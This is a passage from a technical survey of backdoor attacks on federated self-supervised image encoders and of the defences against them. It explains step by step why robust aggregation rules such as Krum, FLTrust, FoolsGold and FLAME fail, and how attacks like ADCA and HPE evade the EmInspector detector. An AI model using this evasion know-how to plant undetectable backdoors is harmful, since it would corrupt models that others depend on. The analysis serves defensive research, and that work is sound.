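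Seddik and colleagues combine this natural fading with checks on about 10% of the training steps and penalties for trainers that fail them. An FSSL server can't copy these checks directly, because they require a way to verify updates and the clients' images are private. The defence also assumes attackers don't know when training will end, since otherwise they could plant the backdoor in the last few steps.

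The server could keep the final round secret for the same reason, or finish training with only clients it trusts. In the HPE experiment, however, both backdoors remained after 100 benign rounds.

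## Seven defences from supervised federated learning put to the test

Instead of waiting for a backdoor to fade, a server can try to keep malicious updates out of the average. Rules that filter, clip or reweight what clients upload are called robust aggregation. Qian and colleagues tested seven such defences on FSSL and found that none stopped the attack. All seven came from supervised federated learning and were published between 2017 and 2022.

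The test used Qian and colleagues' alignment attack in their usual federation, where five of the 25 clients were malicious. Each malicious client made ten passes over the data, the first with the ordinary contrastive loss and the other nine with the attack's loss. This schedule should make its encoder harder to detect. The table gives the ASR when all malicious clients shared one trigger.

| Defence | What the server examines | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
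|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 96.89% | 99.53% | 75.25% |
| Krum | distances between models | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |
| Trimmed mean | extreme values of each weight | 99.47% | 99.31% | 97.68% |
| FLTrust | agreement with a trusted model | 99.51% | 99.83% | 99.33% |
| FoolsGold | similarity between clients | 100% | 100% | 86.63% |
| RFLBAT | similarity between clients | 99.80% | 99.18% | 97.34% |
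| FLAME | angles and lengths of updates | 99.40% | 92.94% | 94.30% |
| FLARE | embeddings | 100% | 99.81% | 100% |

The lowest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.40%, under FLAME, and the lowest on CIFAR-100 was 86.63%, under FoolsGold. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Splitting the trigger among the malicious clients made little difference on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On CIFAR-100, the ASR with a split trigger ranged from 73.10%, under FoolsGold, to 99.83%.

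In 18 of the 21 cases in the table, the ASR was higher with a defence than without one. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the undefended figures seem to come from runs without the ordinary first pass, and the ASR on CIFAR-100 swings from round to round. But several of the defences could well strengthen the attack, because they favour models that resemble the others, and the attack's loss keeps a malicious encoder close to a clean one.

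### Distances between weights: Krum and trimmed mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for clients that might send anything at all, whether through a fault or through malice. They proved that one such client, if it knows the other updates, can make a weighted average come out at any value it likes. Krum therefore doesn't average. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ uploaded models are malicious and gives each model $V_i$ a score:

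$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert V_i - V_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ models closest to $V_i$. The model with the lowest score becomes the new global model.

Suppose each model has only one weight. Four benign clients upload −1.0, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.1, a malicious client uploads 0.1, and the server assumes one attacker. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each model's score covers the two models nearest to it.

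| Model | Two nearest models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.4 and 0.1 | 0.36 + 1.21 = 1.57 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 and −1.0 | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 |
| 0.1 (malicious) | 0.5 and −0.4 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 |

Krum picks the malicious model because it lies closest to its neighbours. With a single weight this would be harmless, since 0.1 is close to the benign average of 0.05. But an encoder has millions of weights, so it can contain a backdoor even when its total distance from the benign models is small.

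The benign encoders in the test were probably spread out in the same way, because each client trained on its own few classes. The malicious encoders stayed near the middle, and Qian and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to how little their weights differed from those of benign encoders. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) had already reported something similar with labelled data. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring models, excluded honest clients when honest updates varied more than malicious ones.

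A wrong choice by Krum is also harmful because the malicious client's model becomes the entire new encoder for that round. Under FedAvg, the malicious clients supplied only about a fifth of the encoder.

Krum's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this case because Blanchard and colleagues assume that all benign updates come from the same distribution, which is false when clients hold different classes. Qian and colleagues set $f$, the assumed number of malicious clients per round, to 3. With ten models per round, the proof would then also require benign updates to deviate from their average by less than about a ninth of that average's length. More than three malicious clients took part in only about 6% of rounds on average, so underestimating their number can't be the main problem.

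Trimmed mean works on one weight at a time. The server sorts the clients' values for that weight, drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. In the example above, dropping one value at each end leaves −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which raises the malicious client's share of the average from a fifth to a third. Qian and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest of ten values, so the combined share of two malicious clients whose values lay in the middle would also rise from a fifth to a third. Their paper doesn't report where the malicious values lay, so this explanation can't be confirmed or refuted from it.

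Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, gave trimmed mean a guarantee too. For $m$ clients with $n$ examples each, of which a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, they showed that the error in the learned weights is at most of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the model. The result holds for losses with a single, well-defined minimum, and no rule can do better in general. The second term shrinks as more clients join, but the first doesn't. For large networks the omitted dependence matters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), without an assumption about how skewed the updates are, trimmed mean can do worse than the best estimators by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of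 weights. For the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, that is a factor of about 3,300.

Both guarantees concern how well the shared model learns its ordinary task. A backdoored encoder can satisfy them because it also does that task well. *Defending the Edge* (2025) makes the same distinction for supervised learning, where rules with guarantees against untargeted poisoning are still weak against backdoors.

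### Agreement with a trusted model: FLTrust

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset of its own, typically about 100 examples, and trains a copy of the global model on it in every round. It then compares each client's update $g_i$ with its own update $g_0$:

$$T_i = \max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

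The trust score $T_i$ is zero for an update that points away from the server's, so the server ignores that update. The server rescales all other updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust. Rescaling limits the influence of a client that exaggerates its update. The method requires no assumption about how many clients are malicious, but the server's data must resemble the clients' data.

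Qian and colleagues gave the server 100 random training images and trained its model like a benign client's. They say the defence failed because malicious weights differ too little from benign ones, but this remains a conjecture in this case because they don't report the trust scores.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026), which tested FLTrust on federated fine-tuning in October 2026, does report the trust scores. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients 0.16 to 0.29. The scores separated the two groups, but no client scored zero. With two malicious clients at 0.23 and eight honest ones at 0.40, the malicious clients' share of the total weight would fall only from 20% to about 13%. FLTrust slowed the backdoor considerably but didn't eliminate it. Most of each malicious client's data were clean, which may explain why the malicious scores stayed above zero. The same reasoning applies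 to an encoder whose loss also preserves clean embeddings.

Rescaling may have strengthened the attack in FSSL. If a benign update has length 4, a malicious one length 1 and the server's own length 2, rescaling both clients' updates to the server's length halves the benign one and doubles the malicious one. This would explain why the ASR on CIFAR-100 was higher with FLTrust than without it, provided the malicious updates were shorter than the benign ones. Qian and colleagues say that the attack needs only very small changes to the weights, but they don't report the lengths of the updates.

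### Similarity between clients: FoolsGold and RFLBAT

FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that honest clients have different data. The server adds up each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity between each pair of totals. A client's weight is then roughly one minus its highest similarity to any other client.

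Suppose two malicious clients have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and an honest client's highest similarity to any other client is 0.3. FoolsGold initially gives each malicious client a weight of 0.1 and the honest client a weight of 0.7. It then divides each weight by the largest, which gives 0.14 and 1. A last step pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, which leaves the malicious clients with no weight.

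Malicious clients that share a trigger and a reference image, as in BAGEL's shared-target attack, should be an ideal target for FoolsGold. Yet Qian and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% on two of their three datasets. Their general explanation doesn't fit FoolsGold, because it doesn't search for models that stand out from the benign ones.

The two experiments differed in several ways that might matter:

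- BAGEL's malicious clients took part in every attack round, so the server could build up a long history for each. In the other experiment, a client took part in only about 12 of the 30 attack rounds.
- With two classes per client, each CIFAR-10 class belonged to four of the 20 benign clients on average. Honest clients may therefore have resembled one another and lost weight themselves. On CIFAR-100, where FoolsGold did best, the average was below one.
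- For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compare only the output layer, whose weights correspond directly to classes. An encoder has no such layer.

*RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) also relies on malicious updates being alike. Wang, Zhai and colleagues argue that benign and backdoored updates are hard to tell apart in millions of dimensions but separate clearly in two. The server therefore reduces each update to a point on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the updates vary most. It drops points that lie far from all others, sorts the rest into clusters, and computes how similar the original updates in each cluster are. It keeps the cluster with the *lowest* similarity, assuming that backdoored updates resemble each other more than benign ones do. It then removes outliers again and averages the remaining updates.

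This method doesn't need malicious clients to be a minority, but it fails if the two directions show something other than the backdoor. In FSSL with uneven data, the largest differences between updates probably come from the clients' different classes. The clusters would then separate animals from vehicles, and a malicious client could land in the cluster that the server keeps. If the server kept five of ten models, including both malicious ones, the malicious share would rise from 20% to 40%. A plot of the uploaded encoders on RFLBAT's plane would test this, but Qian and colleagues don't show one. RFLBAT's original experiments used digits, handwritten characters and product reviews, all with labels.

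### Clipping and noise: FLAME

FLAME starts from the admission that no filter can catch every backdoored model, because an attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, therefore combine three steps:

1. The server measures the angle between every two models and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them. It discards every model outside that cluster.
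2. It computes the median length of all updates and shortens any longer update to the median.
3. It averages the remaining models and adds random noise in proportion to the median length.

The noise is meant to remove whatever backdoors survive the first two steps. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds enough noise to a result that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular record was in the data. If a model barely depends on any one record, poisoned records should have little effect on it. Nguyen and colleagues prove their results on sensitivity only for linear models and rely on experiments for deep networks.

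The alignment attack seems to get past each of FLAME's steps. A malicious encoder that points in roughly the same direction as the benign ones stays in the main cluster. Clipping shortens only the updates longer than the median. If the updates have lengths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for instance, the server shortens the last two to 4, so a malicious update of length 2 is unchanged and gains relative weight. The noise was evidently mild, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.04% with FLAME and 70.35% without it. More noise might weaken the backdoor, but it would also damage the encoder, and Qian and colleagues tested only one setting.

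FLAME still had the lowest ASR of the seven on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Wang and colleagues got similar results with ADCA, whose ASR was between 87.5% and 92.8% under FLAME and between 89.7% and 93.1% under FLTrust.

### Embeddings: FLARE

*FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examines embeddings instead of weights because a careful attacker can make poisoned weights look normal. The server runs a set of images through every uploaded model and compares the resulting embeddings using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two groups of points are. In its simplest form, this is the distance between their averages. FLARE treats models whose embeddings lie far from those of the other models as malicious.

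Here Qian and colleagues support their explanation with direct evidence, a plot of the embeddings that 40 benign and 10 backdoored encoders gave to the same image. The backdoored encoders' embeddings lay close together, inside the region covered by the more scattered benign ones. A defence that discards outliers is therefore more likely to discard a benign client than a backdoored one. Their own defence, EmInspector, makes the opposite assumption and did much better in the same test.

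### The conflict with secure aggregation

All seven defences require the server to have access to each client's individual update. A federation with strict privacy requirements may not allow this, since an individual update can reveal something about the images used to compute it. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, gives the server only the sum of the updates.

In a simple version, clients add random numbers to their weights that cancel out in the sum. If one client's weight is 3 and another's is 5, the two can secretly agree on a random number, such as 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the second sends 5 − 40 = −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct sum, but it can't learn anything about either weight from one message alone.

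Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can't compute distances for Krum, sort values for trimmed mean or run a single client's encoder for FLARE. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes secure aggregation isn't used. Of FLAME's three steps, only adding noise would still work unchanged, though the server would need another way to choose how much to add.

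One way to combine the two is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without seeing each other's inputs. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that uses this method to cluster and clip hidden updates. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) does the same for a rule like Krum. Each client splits its update into coded pieces and distributes them to the other clients, which can then compute distances between updates without learning their contents. A cryptographic commitment prevents clients from handing out inconsistent pieces.

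Neither scheme would have helped in the test above, because hiding the updates doesn't make Krum or FLAME better at detecting a malicious encoder. Defences that examine embeddings look more promising for FSSL, but they are harder to combine with secrecy because the parties would have to run whole encoders on images inside the secure computation. That takes far more computation than measuring distances.

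A server could also sum updates securely in small groups and inspect only the totals. This adds little overhead, but it hides a malicious client among the others in its group, and the server has to discard the whole group to remove one client.

### What has followed

The seven defences are four to nine years old, but they are still the usual test for new attacks on FSSL. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested HPE against five of them (Krum, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLARE) and against EmInspector. Research on supervised federated learning has meanwhile advanced in theory, testing and design.

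Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and tightened the known bounds for Krum. They measure robustness by how accurately a rule estimates the average of the honest updates. An encoder can be close to that average and still contain a backdoor, so the proof gives little assurance against backdoors.

The older aggregation rules also fail in supervised federated learning. In the supervised benchmark *BackFed* (2025), whose results broadly agree with those from FSSL, trimmed mean and the median failed against attacks that lasted several rounds, and no robust aggregation rule reliably stopped triggers that the attacker had optimised.

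However, Krum can work against weaker attackers. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested it on language models whose training data contained poisoned examples. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequencies in an update, kept the ASR near zero as long as clean clients were in the majority, but failed once poisoned examples were spread thinly over many clients. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median, did not stop the ASR from rising. The poisoned clients in that experiment used no special loss to keep their weights close to clean ones, which supports the view that Krum fails in FSSL because the attacker controls the training.

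*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) lists two further designs. FLAIR filters clients by a "flip score", based on how strongly their updates reverse direction, and FilterFL tries to isolate what an update adds to the model and remove the part that belongs to a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) also covers defences that clean the model after aggregation, including one that fine-tunes the global model on a small benign dataset with an unusual schedule of learning rates. An FSSL server could try this with unlabelled images, but HPE's backdoor survived 100 rounds of ordinary benign training on many more images, so any improvement would have to come from the schedule.

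The FSSL tests described so far do not include FLAIR, FilterFL, FreqFed or FoundationFL. FreqFed would be a natural one to test first, because it did well where Krum did and examines a different property of the update. A fair test would use malicious clients that control their own training, since testing with poisoned data alone would make the defence look better than it is.

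## EmInspector: detecting clients whose embeddings agree too well

EmInspector, which Qian and colleagues designed for FSSL, removes models whose embeddings are unusually similar to the other models', whereas most of the seven older defences look for models that differ from the rest. In each round, the server runs the same clean images through all the uploaded encoders and compares the embeddings. This requires neither labels nor knowledge of the trigger.

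### Why malicious encoders agree

The idea came from the plot of different encoders' embeddings of a single image, which showed the digit 1. Embeddings from the 40 benign encoders were scattered, while those from the 10 backdoored encoders were close together. The backdoored encoders' embeddings clustered both when the clients had similar data and when each had its own mix of classes. The plot used t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions and preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it can't show how tight the cluster was.

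Benign encoders differ because each client has few images, alters them at random, and trains with a loss that doesn't fix where any particular image should be embedded. Malicious clients in the alignment attack all move the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the same reference image, which they keep where the clean encoder put it.

This goal also affects images without a trigger, because an encoder can't attend only to the trigger. While learning to move a triggered ship towards the trucks, it also moves ordinary ships slightly in that direction. Qian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class and found that the backdoor made other classes more similar to the target class. As attack training continued, the effect grew and then shrank to a stable level, presumably because the encoder learned to rely more on the trigger.

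They support the observation with a short proof. Suppose two malicious encoders give the reference image the same embedding, and let $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ be the similarities between that embedding and the ones they give to a clean image $x$. The angle between two vectors can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third, so the similarity $s_{ij}$ between the two embeddings of $x$ satisfies

$$s_{ij} \;\ge\; \sigma_i\sigma_j - \sqrt{1-\sigma_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-\sigma_j^2}$$

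If both encoders' embeddings of the image have a similarity of 0.6 to the reference, the bound is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Each embedding is then about 53° from the reference, and the two can be up to 106° apart. At a similarity of 0.9, the bound is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. Each embedding is then about 26° from the reference, and the two can be at most 52° apart.

The proof shows that the lowest possible similarity rises, but the actual similarity may not. Two encoders at 0.6 could still have a similarity of 1, while two at 0.9 might only reach 0.62. The proof also doesn't cover the similarity between malicious and benign encoders, which matters more for detection.

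The loss term that protects clean accuracy probably explains the agreement better. It trains every malicious encoder to embed clean images the way one frozen clean encoder does. If two malicious encoders' embeddings of an image each have a similarity of 0.98 to the frozen encoder's, the same formula gives a similarity of at least 0.92 between them. The loss term therefore makes the attack hard to notice in the accuracy figures but may also allow EmInspector to detect it.

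### Scoring each client

For an inspection image $x$, the server adds up the cosine similarities between client $i$'s embedding and those of all the other clients in the round:

$$d_i(x) = \sum_{j\neq i} s\big(f_i(x),\,f_j(x)\big)$$

It then uses the larger of the mean and the median of these sums as a threshold. A client whose sum reaches the threshold gains one point, and any other client loses one. After repeating this for every inspection image, the server discards the clients with a score above zero and averages the remaining encoders.

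Suppose five clients have sums of 3.1, 3.0, 3.6, 2.8 and 2.9 for one image. The mean is 3.08 and the median 3.0, so the threshold is 3.08. The third client gains a point with 3.6, but so does the first, which is only 0.02 above the threshold. A single image can easily count against an honest client this way. The vote over many images corrects such errors if the honest client falls below the threshold on most of the other images.

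More than half the clients can gain a point on an image, although the larger of the two values is meant to keep that number below half. If the number of clients is odd and the median is above the mean, the middle client reaches the median exactly and also gains a point, so three out of five can gain one.

The comparison also relies on clients starting from the same model, as in FedAvg. Otherwise, equally good encoders could give unrelated embeddings. EmInspector would need changes to work in a federation like Hetero-SSFL, whose clients use different networks. Like the older filters, it needs access to each client's upload, so it conflicts with secure aggregation.

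### Results against the alignment attack

Qian and colleagues tested EmInspector in the same federation as the seven older defences. Five of the 25 clients were malicious, and EmInspector used 100 unlabelled inspection images. The table gives the ASR.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | EmInspector, shared trigger | EmInspector, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.03% | 96.89% | 17.71% | 13.28% |
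| STL-10 | 8.76% | 99.53% | 8.78% | 10.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75% | 75.25% | 0.21% | 0.42% |

EmInspector brought the attack success rate (ASR) almost back to its level without an attack, whereas none of the older defences got it below 73%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 17.71%, compared with 13.03% for a clean encoder. Compared with no attack, accuracy with a shared trigger was 1.0 points lower on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, and slightly higher on STL-10.

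The ASR stayed low when all clients had similar data, even though honest clients should then agree more. With 20% malicious clients, it was 12.09% on CIFAR-10 and 0.94% on CIFAR-100. Changing the balance between the attack terms and the clean-image term from 5:1 to 1:5 also made little difference, with an ASR between 13.6% and 17.7%. With ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG19, the ASR was between 13.6% and 16.0%.

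### Honest clients removed by mistake

EmInspector detected every malicious client in the experiments for which Qian and colleagues report detection rates, but also removed honest ones. The last two columns of the table follow from the average scores. With 100 images, for example, a score of 54 means a client reached the threshold on 77 images and missed it on 23.

| Malicious share | Honest clients removed | Images counting against an honest client | Images counting against a malicious client |
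|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 47 of 100 | – |
| 10% | 20% | 45 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| 20% | 5% | 40 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| 30% | 2.83% | 37 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| 40% | 0% | 30 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

The method makes the most mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some clients always have above-average sums, and when no client is malicious, those clients are all honest. As the share of malicious clients grows, they raise one another's sums, which raises the threshold and leaves more honest clients below it. Using the mean alone as the threshold would have removed 60% of honest clients in a federation with no attackers.

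Removing 35% of the clients in each round lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.06% to 70.64%. The drop could be larger outside the simulation, which gave all 25 clients the same number of images. In a federation of five hospitals, removing one or two in every round might mean losing most of the data on some disease. EmInspector may also repeatedly remove the same clients, namely those whose embeddings are most typical.

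A higher cutoff might avoid most of these mistakes. Qian and colleagues observed that honest clients that were wrongly removed always scored below 10, while malicious ones always scored above 40. A cutoff of 25 instead of zero would have separated the two groups completely, although it would make a less conspicuous attack easier to miss. They tried a different improvement, which requires the server to know roughly what share of clients is malicious. When 10% of clients were malicious, the server counted only the highest 20% to 30% of sums on each image as suspicious. This reduced the share of honest clients removed from 20% to zero, and the server still caught every malicious one.

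### How many inspection images?

Ten inspection images were enough for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 for STL-10. To see why more images help, suppose the images are independent and each counts against an honest client with probability 0.40 and a malicious one with probability 0.77, as in the 20% row above. With ten images, the server would remove an honest client about 17% of the time and miss a malicious one about 6% of the time. With 100 images, both rates would be below 2%. The measured removal rate for honest clients was 5%, so the images are evidently not fully independent, and a client that is typical on one image tends to be typical on others.

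The images don't have to resemble the clients' data. Traffic signs from GTSRB also worked for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, so a server could use any public collection. Qian and colleagues also replaced the images with random numbers, but this worked only when 40% of the clients were malicious. With fewer, the server made many more mistakes.

### Attackers who know about the defence

In the main tests, the malicious clients didn't know that the server was using EmInspector. Qian and colleagues also tried three attacks in which the clients knew. In the first, each malicious client used a different reference image. In the second, each first trained the clean encoder on its own images, so that they no longer all imitated the embeddings of the same encoder. When 20% or 30% of clients were malicious, the ASR in these two tests stayed between 13.9% and 15.5% on CIFAR-10, below 9.1% on STL-10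 and below 0.7% on CIFAR-100.

These results are weaker evidence for the defence than they look, because they don't include the ASR of the modified attacks without EmInspector. The attack depends heavily on the choice of reference image, so malicious clients using different images may have planted a weaker backdoor even without the defence, in which case EmInspector isn't responsible for all of the drop in ASR. Reporting how many malicious clients the server detected would have avoided this problem.

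In the third attack, the malicious clients replaced cosine similarity in their loss with mean squared error or cross-entropy. Neither substitute worked in the tested setup, even without a defence, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was at most 18.57%. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether EmInspector can detect a working attack that uses a different loss.

### Two newer attacks that EmInspector doesn't stop

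Wang and colleagues later tested EmInspector against their own attacks, ADCA and HPE, and the backdoor survived in both cases. The table compares their ASR under EmInspector with the result for the alignment attack. The second HPE row is for a version that scales up the malicious client's update to outweigh the honest ones.

| Attack | Malicious clients | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
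| Alignment attack, shared trigger | 5 of 25 | 17.71% | 8.78% | 0.21% |
| ADCA | 5 of 25 | 51.36% | 50.43% | 45.36% |
| HPE | 1 of 5 | 94.37% | 92.16% | – |
| HPE, scaled update | 1 of 5 | 96.43% | 93.22% | – |

The federation sizes for HPE are those of its main experiments, since the table of defence results doesn't list a different setup.

EmInspector still helped considerably against ADCA, since none of the four other defences Wang and colleagues tested got the ASR below 85%. But an ASR around 50% is far too high for a usable encoder. Against HPE, EmInspector was hardly better than the older defences. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a lower ASR with FoolsGold (92.28%) than with EmInspector, and on STL-10 the best of the other five defences was only 1.4 points behind EmInspector. IPBA had also succeeded against EmInspector.

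The same team designed and tested all three attacks, just as EmInspector's designers ran the tests in which it succeeded. Qian and colleagues published their code, so an independent group could repeat both sets of experiments.

### Why the signal weakens

EmInspector's score depends less on agreement among malicious clients than readers might expect from its name for the problem. If two of the ten clients in a round are malicious, each malicious client's sum contains nine similarities, one with the other malicious client and eight with honest clients.

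Suppose there are eight honest clients and two malicious ones. The similarity between two honest encoders is typically 0.6, and between the two malicious ones it is 0.95. If a malicious and an honest encoder have a similarity of 0.7, each malicious client's sum is 0.95 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.55 and each honest client's is 7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 5.6, so the malicious clients stand out. If the similarity between malicious and honest encoders is 0.5 instead, the sums are 4.95 and 5.2. The server would then tend to remove honest clients, even though the malicious clients agree with each other as closely as before.

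EmInspector therefore detects encoders that are near the centre of the whole group. The alignment attack puts its encoders there by tying them to the clean encoder that every client started training from. If an attack left its encoders about as far from the centre as the honest ones, it would produce no clear signal, whether or not the malicious encoders resembled one another.

This could explain ADCA's result, since its malicious clients start each round from a joint encoder of their own instead of the global one. Splitting the trigger can't be the whole reason, because EmInspector stopped the split version of the alignment attack in a federation of the same size. Plotting ADCA's embeddings alongside those of honest clients would test this explanation.

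HPE's loss is a more likely reason it escapes detection than the use of only one malicious client in its main experiments. That client keeps training with the ordinary contrastive loss alongside the attack terms, so its embeddings of clean images should vary much as an honest client's do. A lone malicious client has no partners to agree with, but EmInspector can still detect it. When 10% of Qian and colleagues' clients were malicious, more than half of the rounds that included any malicious clients would have had just one, and EmInspector still found them all.

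This explanation doesn't fit IPBA, because its encoder loss closely resembles that of the alignment attack. But IPBA and HPE both use a federation of five clients, where each sum contains only four similarities and mistakes have larger consequences. If the server removes two honest clients and misses the malicious one, the malicious share of the average rises from 20% to 33%. A few missed rounds might be enough for HPE to succeed, because its backdoor fades slowly.

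Running the alignment attack with EmInspector in a five-client federation would show whether the small number of clients is the cause. Reporting how often the server removes the malicious client would also help, because the ASR alone doesn't show whether the detector never works or only fails occasionally.

### Two different clusters

Wang and colleagues found that, within an encoder backdoored by BADFSS, triggered images formed a cluster apart from clean ones. This does not contradict EmInspector's premise that malicious embeddings lie among the benign ones, because the two findings come from different comparisons.

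| | EmInspector | The plot of BADFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Images | one clean image | many clean and triggered images |
| Encoders | many, from different clients | one backdoored encoder |
| Cluster | embeddings from malicious clients | embeddings of triggered images |
| Position | among those of benign clients | apart from those of clean images |

Two malicious encoders may give nearly the same embedding to a photo of a ship without a trigger, well within the range of the honest clients' embeddings. Either encoder may also place pictures of ships, cats and frogs with the trigger together in a separate region. Both can be true because the first comparison involves no triggered images and the second involves only one encoder.

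The server can make only the first comparison because it has neither the trigger nor the clients' images. IPBA was designed to remove the second cluster by mixing triggered embeddings with clean ones. This mixing doesn't by itself hide a malicious encoder from EmInspector, so something else must explain why IPBA succeeds against it.

A defence for federated prompt learning, a related kind of training, does use the second cluster. In this training, clients keep a public image encoder such as CLIP frozen and train only a short input that guides it. *SABRE-FL* (2025) assumes that the frozen encoder places triggered images at some minimum distance from clean ones. Its detector learns to tell the two apart from examples of clean and poisoned embeddings of Caltech-101, a public image dataset. The server runs the detector on embeddings that the clients submit and excludes a fixed number of clients,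 those with the most suspicious embeddings.

This approach would be hard to transfer to FSSL. The encoder changes every round, so a detector trained on embeddings from one round may not work on those from later rounds. Clients also normally send only weights, and sharing embeddings of private images would raise the same privacy problem as FedCA's dictionary. IPBA's mixed embeddings would be another obstacle.

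### Other defences for FSSL

Few other defences were designed for the same problem as EmInspector. When Wang and colleagues tested ADCA against five defences in 2026, EmInspector was the only one that came from research on FSSL. Two of the others, PatchSearch and PoisonCAM, were designed for self-supervised learning on a single machine. PatchSearch finds poisoned training images by looking for suspicious regions in them, while PoisonCAM tries to mask the trigger. ADCA's ASR remained between 85% and 91% under both. Methods that clean the training images are also poorly suited to model poisoning, because the malicious client controls its own images and has no reason to clean them.

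*A lightweight blockchain-based defense method for federated self-supervised learning* (Rezaei and Palmieri, 2026) proposes BCH-FedSSL, which replaces the central server with aggregation on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly alter. Rezaei and Palmieri report that when clients had similar data, the method improved performance under a poisoning attack by 30% on CIFAR-10, 27% on CIFAR-100 and 31% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

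Gains this large suggest that the attack openly damaged the encoder rather than planting a backdoor. A blockchain can show who uploaded which weights and prevent a dishonest server from changing them. But it records a backdoored encoder just as it records a clean one, so it still needs a rule like EmInspector's to decide which uploads to accept.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) offers another idea, from research on labelled data. Clients share a representation, much like an encoder, but each keeps its own final layers. These layers account for differences between the clients' data, which makes it easier for the server to combine the shared part robustly. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack by 38 to 42 points compared with a single common model. FSSL clients could keep their projection heads local in the same way, though the benefit might be smaller because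 the heads don't assign classes. As with the blockchain, the reported gain is in accuracy, not in resistance to backdoors.

A defence could also repair the encoder after aggregation instead of screening the uploads. *SSLDefender* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses knowledge distillation to help a self-supervised encoder unlearn its backdoor. The method was not designed specifically for federations, but it could repair the combined encoder without access to individual uploads, so unlike EmInspector it could work alongside secure aggregation.

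## Checking the finished encoder for a backdoor

Anyone who holds the finished encoder can examine it without access to the clients' images or uploads. They can search the encoder for a trigger, check each picture before a classifier uses it, or retrain the encoder to erase a possible backdoor. Researchers developed most of these methods on centrally trained encoders.

### Searching for a trigger: DECREE and Neural Cleanse

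*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which needs neither labels nor a classifier. It relies on a side effect of many backdoors, whose triggers make the embeddings of unrelated pictures almost identical. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder, the average cosine similarity between random pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

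DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect:

1. It starts with some unlabelled pictures and a random trigger, which consists of a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$. For each pixel, the mask gives the share, from 0 to 1, that the pattern replaces.
2. It adds the trigger to every picture $x$, which gives $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$.
3. It runs the altered pictures through the encoder $f$ and averages the cosine similarity $s$ over all pairs.
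4. It adjusts the pattern and the mask to solve

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} s\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

5. It divides the size of the mask by the largest possible size of an input, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

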